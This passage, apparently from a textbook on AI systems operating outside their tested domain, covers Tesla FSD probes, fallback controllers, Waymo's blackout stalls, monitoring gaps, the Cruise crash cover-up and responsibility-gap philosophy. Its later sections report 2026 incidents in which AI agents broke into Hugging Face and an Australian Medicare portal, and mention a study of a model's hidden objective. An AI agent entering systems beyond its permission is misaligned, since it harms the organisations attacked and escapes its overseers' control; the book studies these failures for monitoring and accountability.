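The answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on false alarms, but the answer about timing was still due on the original date. Outsiders may not see the figures. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently, including explanations of how FSD performs in reduced visibility, saying competitors could use them.

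On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he or she had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends cautions that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that visibility played a part. If the driver's account is right, even a prompt alert would have had to wake the driver before he or she could respond.

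In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), driver monitoring now works better when drivers wear hats or sunglasses but is less strict in the higher-speed driver profiles. Looser monitoring at higher speeds looks like a mistake, since the car travels farther during each second of inattention. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. If that is true, drivers will have far fewer failures to catch, and Mackworth's results suggest that they will be worse at catching them.

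### Responses that don't need the driver

If the driver may be too slow, the car needs a way to reach safety by itself. Engineers sometimes pair a complicated controller with a much simpler one, a design known as a *Simplex architecture*. The complicated controller drives the car. The simple one can do only a few things, such as brake in a straight line, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. At every step, a switch checks whether the simple controller could still bring the car to safety after one more step of the complicated one. If it couldn't, the switch immediately gives control to the simple controller.

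For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the complicated controller may keep control only while

g − (v·Δ + a·Δ²/2) ≥ (v + a·Δ)² / (2b)

where g is the gap to the obstacle, Δ the length of a step, a the hardest the car could accelerate during it, and b its deceleration when braking. At 30 metres a second, with steps of a tenth of a second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s², the switch takes over when the gap falls below 79 metres. No person has to react.

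The guarantee depends on knowing the gap g. If the cameras miss the vehicle ahead, as in some of the Tesla crashes, the switch has no gap to check and doesn't activate the simple controller. The design therefore protects well against bad decisions by a learned planner, but not when the perception system misses an object. A separate sensor such as radar could measure the gap, but engineers would have to verify that sensor too.

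A car can also keep driving in a reduced mode, usually at a lower speed. The inequality for stopping in time gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance it can see. The table uses a visibility of 60 metres, the limit for the worst fog grade in the self-parking example, and braking at 6 m/s².

| Time before the brakes come on | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s (the car brakes by itself) | 86 km/h |
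| 2.7 s (about the average driver) | 55 km/h |
| 10 s (a long handover) | 21 km/h |

On a wet road all three speeds would be lower. Slowing down does little harm if the alarm was false, and it gives the driver more time, so a car can slow down before requesting help. But a car doing 55 km/h on a motorway where lorries are doing 90 is a hazard to vehicles coming up behind it.

Remote help is slower than any of these. The vehicle sends its camera images to a person in an office, who answers a question or confirms a plan. The answer can take from a few seconds to several minutes, so the vehicle has to be somewhere it can wait. Remote help therefore suits a robotaxi stopped at a confusing junction, but it is too slow for a car heading towards a lorry at 30 metres a second.

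### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the obvious last resort, and for some systems it does no harm. The invoice-paying agent can leave an unusual invoice for a person to handle, unless it has cancelled an old payment and not yet sent the new one. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but if its estimate of its runway position can no longer be trusted, it can usually climb away and try again with other instruments.

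Road vehicles are harder to make safe after an alarm, because a car that stops in the fast lane, on a level crossing or in front of a fire station may be in more danger, or cause more, than if it had kept going. The safest place to stop might be a lay-by 500 metres further on, but a car whose cameras have failed can't be relied on to reach it. Designers therefore have to rank the options for each kind of failure and make sure the car keeps enough working equipment to carry out the best one available.

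A stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for hundreds. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis there have no driver to take over. Videos showed several of them stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

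Dark traffic lights were within the cars' domain. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it designed the cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

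Suppose remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour and normally get 100. If 600 requests arrive within a few minutes, the last car waits about two hours. With twice as many staff, it would still wait an hour. A company that plans for the average number of requests assumes that cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut makes them all need help for the same reason. The stationary cars also block the traffic behind them, including the people on their way to move them.

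The city's account of the consequences is worse than Waymo's. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) report on a March 2026 public hearing, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand, and emergency workers handled at least two of those themselves. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

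The two accounts are compatible, since Waymo counts the junctions its cars crossed while the city counts the cars that got stuck. But the 7,000 crossings are a weak defence, because a small share of cars waiting a long time in the wrong places can block a street however well the rest drive.

Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. Pulling over was a better fallback than waiting in the road, and it would have helped more if it had come sooner. The company has since been giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because the cars could already handle these junctions, and waiting for confirmation had become the main source of delay. But it also removes a check, so a person is less likely to catch the mistake if a car misjudges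 a junction during the next outage.

It also fixes only this cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that has lost its connection can't request help or receive an order to park. It would need to find a harmless place to stop on its own, and to detect when a street has to stay clear for fire engines.

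Other fallbacks have the same weakness. A hospital might pass uncertain scans to its doctors, who can handle 200 in every 1,000. If a software update to the scanners makes the classifier uncertain about 800, the doctors get four times as many scans as they can handle that day, and patients wait. Testing the fallback on one scan or one car would not reveal this. It has to be tested with the whole fleet failing at once, fewer staff than usual and poor communications.

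Outsiders can't yet make that calculation for San Francisco. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and described better training and a new system for prioritising problems. But its representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars there are per remote operator, or when the company would have more capacity.

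## Why do organisations notice late?

Waymo heard about its stalled cars quickly because the cars had sent it requests. In most failures, the system sends no such request. A model misreads invoices for months, or an agent enters a computer system it has no permission to use, and the organisation behind it finds out late, sometimes from a journalist or the victim. Organisations notice late partly because their detectors are weak. But sometimes someone at the organisation already has the evidence, or it is stored on one of the organisation's computers, and it doesn't reach anyone who can act on it.

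*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, gives the broadest account of the causes. It draws on three workshops with practitioners and on 87 papers. The report is good evidence of what people who monitor AI find difficult, but it does not show how common each difficulty is, because nobody counted the organisations that have it.

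### The developer and the deployer each know half

The developer knows what was in the training data and what the tests covered, while the deployer knows which scanners, roads or invoices the system now handles. Someone has to compare the two to tell whether conditions have changed. For example, reweighting calibration pictures for fog requires the old share of foggy pictures, which the developer has on file, and the new share, which the deployer has to measure.

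Developers of general-purpose models often don't know how people use them, as Rao and colleagues note, unless a deployer monitors the use and passes the information on. Deployers know just as little about the model. In one experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One team is thin evidence, but most deployers are in that team's position. (Epic's first sepsis model is a milder case, since the hospitals knew their patients but Epic had chosen the definition of sepsis.)

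Organisations can have good reasons not to share usage logs. The logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and a developer may have promised its business customers not to disclose their logs. These reasons are weaker for summaries. A hospital can tell a developer that half its scans now come from an older scanner without sending any scans. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central organisation to receive even a summary.

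### Nobody owns the monitoring

Workshop participants repeatedly asked who should monitor a deployed system, who should fix the problems that monitoring finds, and who has the power to act on them. People who work on the subject still hadn't settled these questions in 2025, which suggests that many organisations haven't either.

Failures can go unnoticed when several parties each monitor only part of a system. Suppose the invoice-paying agent runs on one company's model inside another company's accounting software. The model's developer checks that its servers respond, the software supplier checks that invoices load, and the accounts department checks that the monthly total looks normal. But nobody compares the amounts paid with the amounts on the invoices.

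Some participants wanted organisations to record a system's normal performance at the start and set limits that trigger a review. Others said it was unclear what anyone should do after finding an anomaly. A limit is little use unless a particular person receives the alarm and is allowed to switch the system off.

Participants also said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Qualified staff are hard to find. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies, even those exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. In their review, Naveed and colleagues found that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face, and that there are few automated monitoring tools that users can adapt to their own systems. Methods for tracking accuracy and drift are more mature than methods for checking whether a system is used responsibly, so a company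 that wants to monitor more than accuracy may have to build some of the tools itself.

### Missing logs and missing answers

When an agent pays the wrong amount, the model's developer may have logged the text the model produced, the accounting software the instruction, and the bank the payment. Without a shared reference number, these records are hard to connect. Rao and colleagues list this kind of fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring, and note that there is still no standard way to identify which agent did what.

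Even complete logs may lack reliable labels, which was part of Tesla's trouble in identifying FSD crashes. Asking users is a poor substitute for labels. Participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users respond. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users got a wrong answer, and half of them complain, while 2% of the other 950 send compliments. The company receives 25 complaints and 19 compliments, so 57% of its feedback is negative although only 5% of the answers were wrong. A rise in complaints could still be a useful warning, provided people haven't become more inclined to complain. But users can report only the errors they recognise, and they may not report errors that benefit them, such as an overpayment to a supplier.

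### New uses and new versions

People also start using a system for tasks nobody tested it on. Suppose a hospital buys a language model to summarise discharge letters, and doctors begin asking it about drug doses. The hospital sees more requests, which looks like success, and its checks on summaries still show good results, but nobody checks the model's answers about doses.

An organisation may not know that its staff are using a model. Participants in the NIST workshops described employees who have an approved AI tool but send some questions through personal accounts. Even when an organisation has records of conversations, it may not be able to tell for certain what users intended. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models, has this limitation.

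The model may also change, because a developer that runs it on its own servers can replace it without the deployer installing anything. If the share of rejected invoices then jumps, the deployer can't tell from that figure whether the invoices or the model changed. Participants complained that vendors release new features too fast for them to arrange monitoring, though they did not complain of secrecy.

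To separate the two, the company can keep 500 old invoices with known answers and run them through the system every morning. The invoices are the same each day, so a lasting change in the results must come from the system. Many models give slightly different answers to the same input, so the company first has to learn how much the results normally vary. If the system usually reads 470 to 480 invoices correctly, a drop to 440 is worth investigating. The test won't detect a new version that is worse only at a kind of invoice missing from the set.

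### Bad news is costly

Rao and colleagues report that organisations have few incentives to disclose incidents, and that disclosure can create legal exposure or reveal trade secrets. One workshop participant said that efforts to track incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Such tracking would miss most failures that are undramatic or that nobody outside the company has noticed.

A company that discloses a failure is certain to suffer some harm immediately, while much of the benefit goes to other companies, which can avoid the same failure. Silence can look like the better choice, especially to people who underestimate how likely the facts are to come out. In the best-documented example, a robotaxi crash, dozens of employees knew the most important fact before the company first briefed its regulators.

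### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman about 6 metres along a street in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) released the investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

At 9:29 pm, a Nissan with a human driver hit the woman as she crossed against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had been tracking her and the Nissan correctly, but its software didn't account for a possible collision between them. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact, which slowed it only from 31 to 30 km/h. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

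The serious error came after the impact. To work out where it had been hit, the car used its last tracking data from *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light. Only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane, had been in the sensors' view, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop.

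The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with the woman underneath, reaching 12 km/h. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software didn't classify this as a place to stop. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified them as part of a person.

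The car finally stopped, ending the dragging, when a check on its own condition found that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and wrongly classed the mismatch as a malfunction. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped there, since it could otherwise have kept going for up to 30 metres or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

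Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that looked only for broken parts would have had nothing to detect before the impact. The design relied on the car being able to locate a person after hitting them. Exponent's comparison with a human driver is much less favourable to the car here, because an alert driver would have known that something had hit the car and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

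### Six hours to find out

The evidence reached Cruise in pieces overnight.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | The crash |
| Later that evening | A contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood that shows how far the car moved |
| 12:53 am | Cruise publishes a statement that doesn't mention the dragging |
| 2:14 am | The car's full 45-second video is ready, but nobody gets a notification |
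| 2:23 am | The contractor's photographs are in the incident database |
| 3:45 am | An engineering director tells colleagues that the car drove on for one or two car lengths |
| 6:28 am | Employees get a notification about the full video |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the public statement |

News of the dragging took more than six hours to circulate within the company. The full video had been ready for an hour and a half by then, but the system sent its notification only after processing all the car's other data. Until then, employees were using a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging.

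The contractor understood at least some of what had happened while he was still at the scene. Someone told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. In Cruise's interviews a week later, one remote operator remembered seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned about the operators Cruise had interviewed only after the company had laid off much of its staff. By then, one declined to talk and another didn't reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

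More than 200 employees passed through the online meeting that Cruise set up that night, so a shortage of people did not cause the delay. They concentrated on news stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. The short clip disproved those stories, which may have made it seem less urgent to ask what happened next. Cruise had a written plan that assigned roles in a serious incident, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it because it needed too much manual work.

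### What Cruise told outsiders

Ignorance no longer explains Cruise's silence after the 6:45 meeting. Its communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely immediately after hitting the woman. An employee wrote that the leadership was leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The public learned of the dragging on October 6, when Forbes reported it, citing a local politician. Cruise had declined to answer the magazine's questions.

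Cruise gave regulators more information, but not a clear account. Before its meeting with Cruise on October 3, NHTSA asked by email whether the car or a remote operator could tell that the woman was trapped. In the preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the biggest issue. The team decided to play the full video and wait for questions. But the presenter played it from a home computer with a poor connection, the picture kept freezing or going blank, and nobody mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours.

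San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the video without interruption that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), however, said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees said they had played the whole video. Investigators couldn't establish from Cruise's records which version the DMV had seen.

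The first written reports to NHTSA, the one-day and ten-day reports, didn't mention the dragging either. A paralegal checked for updates before filing the ten-day report, but nobody had said that the dragging needed to be added. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, also points out that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Still, the investigators had unlimited access to Cruise's documents and published many that embarrass the company. Those documents suggest that Cruise staff planned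 to rely on the video to show regulators the dragging, and to discuss it only if asked. When the connection failed, staff could have disclosed the dragging in a single spoken sentence.

Staying silent was also unlikely to work. An engineer had pointed out that morning that anyone could deduce the movement by comparing the video with social media pictures of where the car ended up.

### What Cruise changed

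On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. But that figure measures how rarely such a collision happens, not what the car does afterwards, and in the only example available, the car had driven on with a person underneath.

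Cruise stopped all its driving operations after the suspension. According to its statement, it also updated the software, filed a recall and created the post of chief safety officer. Vogt and the heads of product and communications left. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

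The software update targeted the errors that Exponent confirmed, so it may well prevent the same sequence of events. No independent evidence shows that the organisational changes would have brought bad news to the right people sooner. GM gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed its driverless service, so those changes were never tested in driverless service.

### The agent incidents of 2026

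The delays were longer in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. From July 11 to 13, agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 20, nine days after the attack began.

OpenAI was running its own agents, so the split between developer and deployer can't explain this delay. But a similar split existed between OpenAI and its victim. A company under attack can examine its own servers, while whoever runs an agent normally holds the records of what it did and why. Until someone connects the two sets of evidence, the victim may not know who attacked it, and the agent's operator may not know that there was an attack.

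The delay was far longer in the second case. On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on the day in August, and another 10 to 40 days to inform the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. During the second, OpenAI already knew, as Cruise did when it stayed silent after its 6:45 meeting, although a company may need some of that time to check what its agent did.

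Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had been involved in breaches, the earliest of which happened in April, two to four months before the disclosure. This interval isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's nine days, because it ends at public disclosure, while OpenAI's ends when the company identified its agents.

These cases can't show how long detection usually takes, and they probably make it look faster than it is, because they leave out any breach from the spring of 2026 that nobody has found yet. Suppose companies find half of all incidents within a week and the other half after a year. Someone who surveyed three months of incidents as soon as the period ended would see only the first half and conclude that detection takes a week at most.

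A company that says it has improved its monitoring could test the claim with drills. It would place a harmless but forbidden action in an agent's records without warning the staff on duty, then time how long word of it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent. The drill should continue until someone has drafted the message to the affected organisation, since that step took at least ten days in the Medicare case.

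## Who is responsible when nobody knew the system had left its domain?

An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Australia's Medicare scheme in June 2026, and OpenAI didn't find out until August. When a machine-learned system leaves its domain of use unnoticed, whether anyone is to blame depends on why nobody noticed. Few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed without warning, but most would blame one who had ignored the brake warning light for a month.

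### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the invoice-paying agent misreads a date and pays a small supplier two months late, and the supplier goes bankrupt. People who ask who was responsible may mean several different things.

- *Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever brought the harm about. The agent's misreading was a cause, and so was the ambiguous date on the invoice.
- *Role responsibility* comes with a job. The head of accounts is responsible for checking payments, whether or not anything goes wrong.
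- *Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame or praise.
- *Legal responsibility* concerns who has to pay compensation or accept punishment under the law.

The questions of who is to blame and who must pay can have different answers. The head of accounts may have checked a sensible sample of payments and deserve no blame, while the company still has to compensate the supplier. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report that divides responsibility gaps into more types. After a crash, there may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Before a crash, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who makes a habit of taking responsibility. An insurance fund could pay every victim, but there might still be nobody to blame.

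### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes the best-known argument that some harms are nobody's responsibility. He starts from how people usually divide responsibility for machines. If a machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the operator, who chose to use it, is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. A written operational design domain (ODD) could divide responsibility for a learned system in the same way, because it shows the deployer the limits of the developer's evidence.

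Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. When a machine learns its behaviour, neither its makers nor its operators have enough knowledge or control.
3. So for some of the harm that such machines do, nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is a Mars rover that learns from camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Another example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who misses an important meeting as a result.

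Matthias also points out that software agents and space vehicles act where their creators can't observe them, so a creator may learn of a fault too late to step in. He considers it unrealistic to expect society to refuse to use such machines.

### How much knowledge and control does it take?

The knowledge premise is too strong if it means that people must be able to predict the particular failure. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but he knows what kind of risk he is taking. Developers often know more than that. In the German flight tests, the network missed 13% of the mannequins even inside its ODD. Anyone who let an air taxi land using that network alone would know enough to deserve blame if it hit a person, even without knowing which person the network would miss. Matthias objects that a statistic can't rule out error and so can't settle who is responsible. But people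 routinely blame one another for taking known risks, even though nobody can guarantee how a risk will turn out.

Matthias also looks for control mainly at the moment of failure, although people often exercise it earlier. The lift's manufacturer couldn't predict each journey, but it could have added an ordinary rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. In another of his examples, a program looks for cancer cells in biopsy images, and its programmer has set it to avoid missing cancers even though this causes more false alarms. The programmer has therefore chosen which errors patients will suffer. Matthias says that the programmer did the best he could and can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms. This may be right, but then the programmer is blameless because he chose well, which doesn't show that nobody was in control.

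Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) allow for such earlier decisions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. On their account, meaningful human control requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved. At least one person who designed or used the system must also understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. Nobody needs to control the system directly. Managers and dog owners similarly answer for behaviour that they supervise but don't directly control.

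The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, such as the lift, because the version running today is no longer the one anybody tested. Road-sign readers and sepsis models usually stay fixed between updates, so developers can test the exact version people will use, but they still can't list every input it gets wrong.

### Ignorance that someone should have prevented

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) accepts that moral responsibility requires relevant knowledge, but adds that this doesn't excuse negligent ignorance. In a standard example from the philosopher Holly Smith (1983), a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes, because he hasn't read a recent article about the danger. He meant well, so if he is to blame, it is for failing earlier to keep up with his reading.

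A monitor that nobody built can be like the article that the doctor didn't read. A developer is culpably ignorant that its car has left its domain if, when it designed the car,

- engineers knew of a method that would probably have detected this kind of exit,
- a careful list of hazards would have included it, and
- the method would have prevented more harm than its false alarms caused, at a reasonable cost.

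If all this is true, the blame falls on the earlier decision to leave the monitor out rather than on what anyone did the night of the crash. Hindsight makes it easy to misjudge whether a careful list of hazards would have included this one. After a crash, the sensor that would have helped looks obvious, though beforehand it may have been one of fifty candidates.

Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that this way of thinking excuses far more people than it seems to. If the people at the meeting didn't realise that they were taking an unreasonable risk, we have to ask who is to blame for their ignorance, and keep going further back until we find someone who knowingly did wrong, which may never happen. Many philosophers reject the demand for a knowing wrongdoer, because it would excuse people who never think about anyone else's safety. In carmaking the search may end sooner anyway. The industry's functional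 safety standard requires a safety case, so someone has probably approved the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

### When no known monitor would have worked

Sometimes a system leaves its domain in a way that no monitor anyone knows how to build would detect. Nobody is then to blame for leaving out a monitor, but someone may still be to blame for deploying the system.

One reason to blame a company for a failure it couldn't detect is that it knew such failures would happen, even if it didn't know what they would look like. No detector can recognise every unfamiliar input, so a company that puts cars on public roads exposes strangers to failures it can't detect. Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for the result. In Danaher's version of one of his examples, hospital managers let a machine allocate their resources, and something goes wrong. The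 managers would have been responsible if they had made the allocation themselves, so by his argument they are no less responsible for handing it to a machine.

On the other hand, societies accept many risks that nobody can detect in advance. Regulators approve new drugs whose side effects may be too rare for any trial to find. Danaher replies to Di Nucci that a decision to delegate can be fully justified even if the resulting decision is not.

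The size of the risk therefore matters, and developers may not know it. On US roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars cause less than one death per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. The same calculation requires about 300 dangerous cases to establish a miss rate below 1%. After 5 million miles without a death, the company could claim only a rate below one death per 1.7 million miles or so. Before a large deployment, then, road tests alone can't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

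A company can still control how it deploys its cars. It can start with a few cars at low speeds, look for failures that nobody predicted, and stop when it finds one. If it does this, has good evidence that the cars are otherwise safe, and is honest about the remaining risk, an undetectable failure looks more like an accident than a wrong. If it puts thousands of cars on fast roads at once, the deployment itself seems culpable, even though no monitor would have helped. After the first crash, the company can look for a monitor or exclude those conditions from the ODD, so a second crash of the same kind would be much harder to excuse.

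### One crash in three versions

Suppose a bus company runs a driverless shuttle on a short route through a town. A supervisor in a control room can stop it remotely. One morning the shuttle fails to detect a cyclist, hits her and breaks her leg.

- *The ignored alarm.* Fog has taken the shuttle outside its domain. Its monitor raises an alarm, but the supervisor has already had forty false alarms that week and dismisses it.
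- *The missing sensor.* The fog is the same, but there is no alarm, because the developer left out a visibility sensor that competing shuttles have.
- *The strange jacket.* The air is clear. The cyclist's jacket has a new reflective pattern, and the network's features for it are the same as for an empty road. No known detector would have flagged the image.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides them into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept the gaps without much concern, and those who are concerned about them.

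Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility gaps do not exist. If responsibility leads back to a human, there is no gap. If neither a human nor the machine is a fitting target of blame, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand someone to blame. Peter Königs (2022) argues that people who believe in gaps haven't made clear when gaps occur, and that gaps are not much of a problem even if they do occur.

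Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a *tragic choice*, someone has to sacrifice one moral obligation to another, like a doctor with two patients and one ventilator. Whoever makes the choice may suffer guilt and blame, however well they choose. A machine can choose without suffering, so delegating the choice spares people that burden, but only if nobody insists on blaming a person for the result. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable.

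Christian List has written about *group agents*, such as companies, which can be responsible for a decision even when no single member is. He argues that some AI systems may be similar enough to these groups to bear a form of responsibility themselves.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and a distraction from *control gaps*. A control gap is a mismatch between the control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate, so it can exist long before anyone is hurt. They suggest four ways to close such gaps: making the artificial agent a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, using safety engineering, and using social control.

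None of these philosophers wrote about the shuttle, but the table shows where their arguments seem to lead.

| | Ignored alarm | Missing sensor | Strange jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The supervisor is responsible, having had a warning and the power to stop | The developer is responsible if the omission counts as a flaw in construction | Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost |
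| Tigard | The supervisor is responsible, perhaps with whoever set the alarm | The people who left out the sensor are responsible | Nobody is to blame, and there is no gap |
| Königs | As for Tigard | As for Tigard | There may be a gap, but it is no great cause for concern |
| Danaher | There was no tragic choice, so there is no reason to welcome a gap | As for the ignored alarm | Perhaps nobody should take the blame, and a social insurance fund could pay |
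| List | The bus company may share responsibility with the supervisor | The developer is responsible as a company, even if no one employee is | The shuttle could be responsible only if it were a far more capable agent |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | The supervisor may have had less control than the job required | The developer left open a control gap that it could have closed | A control gap remains, and lower speeds or fewer routes would reduce the danger |

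They mostly agree about the ignored alarm and the missing sensor, because in both cases some person or company knew enough, or should have. Their serious disagreement is about the jacket. Tigard's answer is neat, but the cyclist still has a broken leg and needs an explanation and compensation. Somebody can owe her both without deserving blame, so the absence of a culprit doesn't mean that nobody owes her anything.

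Danaher's argument is of limited help here because the shuttle never detected the cyclist, so it made no trade-off between her safety and anyone else's. The closest thing to a tragic choice was probably setting the alarm threshold, since a more sensitive monitor would have stopped the shuttle in traffic more often and put other people at risk. But engineers made that choice themselves rather than delegating it to the shuttle.

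The supervisor who ignored the alarm is also easier to excuse if nearly all the alarms were false, because most people would start to dismiss them. Much of the blame then belongs to whoever gave the supervisor that monitor. The idea of a control gap is useful here because it draws attention to what the supervisor could realistically do.

Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the older concept into *epistemic responsibility gaps*, which concern knowledge, and *control misalignments*. For example, if the shuttle kept poor records, investigators might be unable to tell whether the supervisor had received an alarm. Better logs would solve that problem, but they wouldn't give the supervisor any more control.

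### When two parties each have half the control

In practice the developer and the deployer may both have to act to prevent a crash. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, analyse such cases mathematically. They count a party i as responsible for a bad outcome if i had an action a_i such that

for every combination of the other parties' actions, a_i prevents the outcome.

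If nobody meets this condition, there is a responsibility gap. If two or more parties meet it, responsibility is *diffused*, which can lead them to blame each other. This definition concerns control, not what anyone knew.

Suppose the developer can fit a fog sensor and the bus company can staff the control room. The shuttle avoids the cyclist only if both act.

| | Control room staffed | Control room unstaffed |
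|---|---|---|
| Sensor fitted | No crash | Crash |
| No sensor | Crash | Crash |

If both fail, neither is responsible by this definition, because neither alone could have guaranteed the cyclist's safety. Jiang and Naumov give a real example with the same structure. In many US states, a condemned prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it.

Having the parties decide in turn only partly closes the gap in responsibility. If the bus company knows that there is a sensor and still leaves the control room empty, it is responsible. But if the developer leaves out the sensor, nobody is responsible. This seems wrong, and the problem is probably the requirement that one party be able to guarantee safety. Jiang and Naumov mention an alternative view, that a party is responsible if its own action guaranteed the harm. Leaving out the sensor guaranteed the crash, so the developer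 is responsible on that view.

The gap also disappears if each party has the option of not going ahead. The developer could have declined to sell the shuttle and the bus company could have declined to run it, and either decision would have prevented the crash. Both are then responsible, so there is diffusion of responsibility instead of a gap. Real projects have many more parties, and Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general, even when each party acts only once in a fixed order.

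### From an incomplete specification to an unpaid victim

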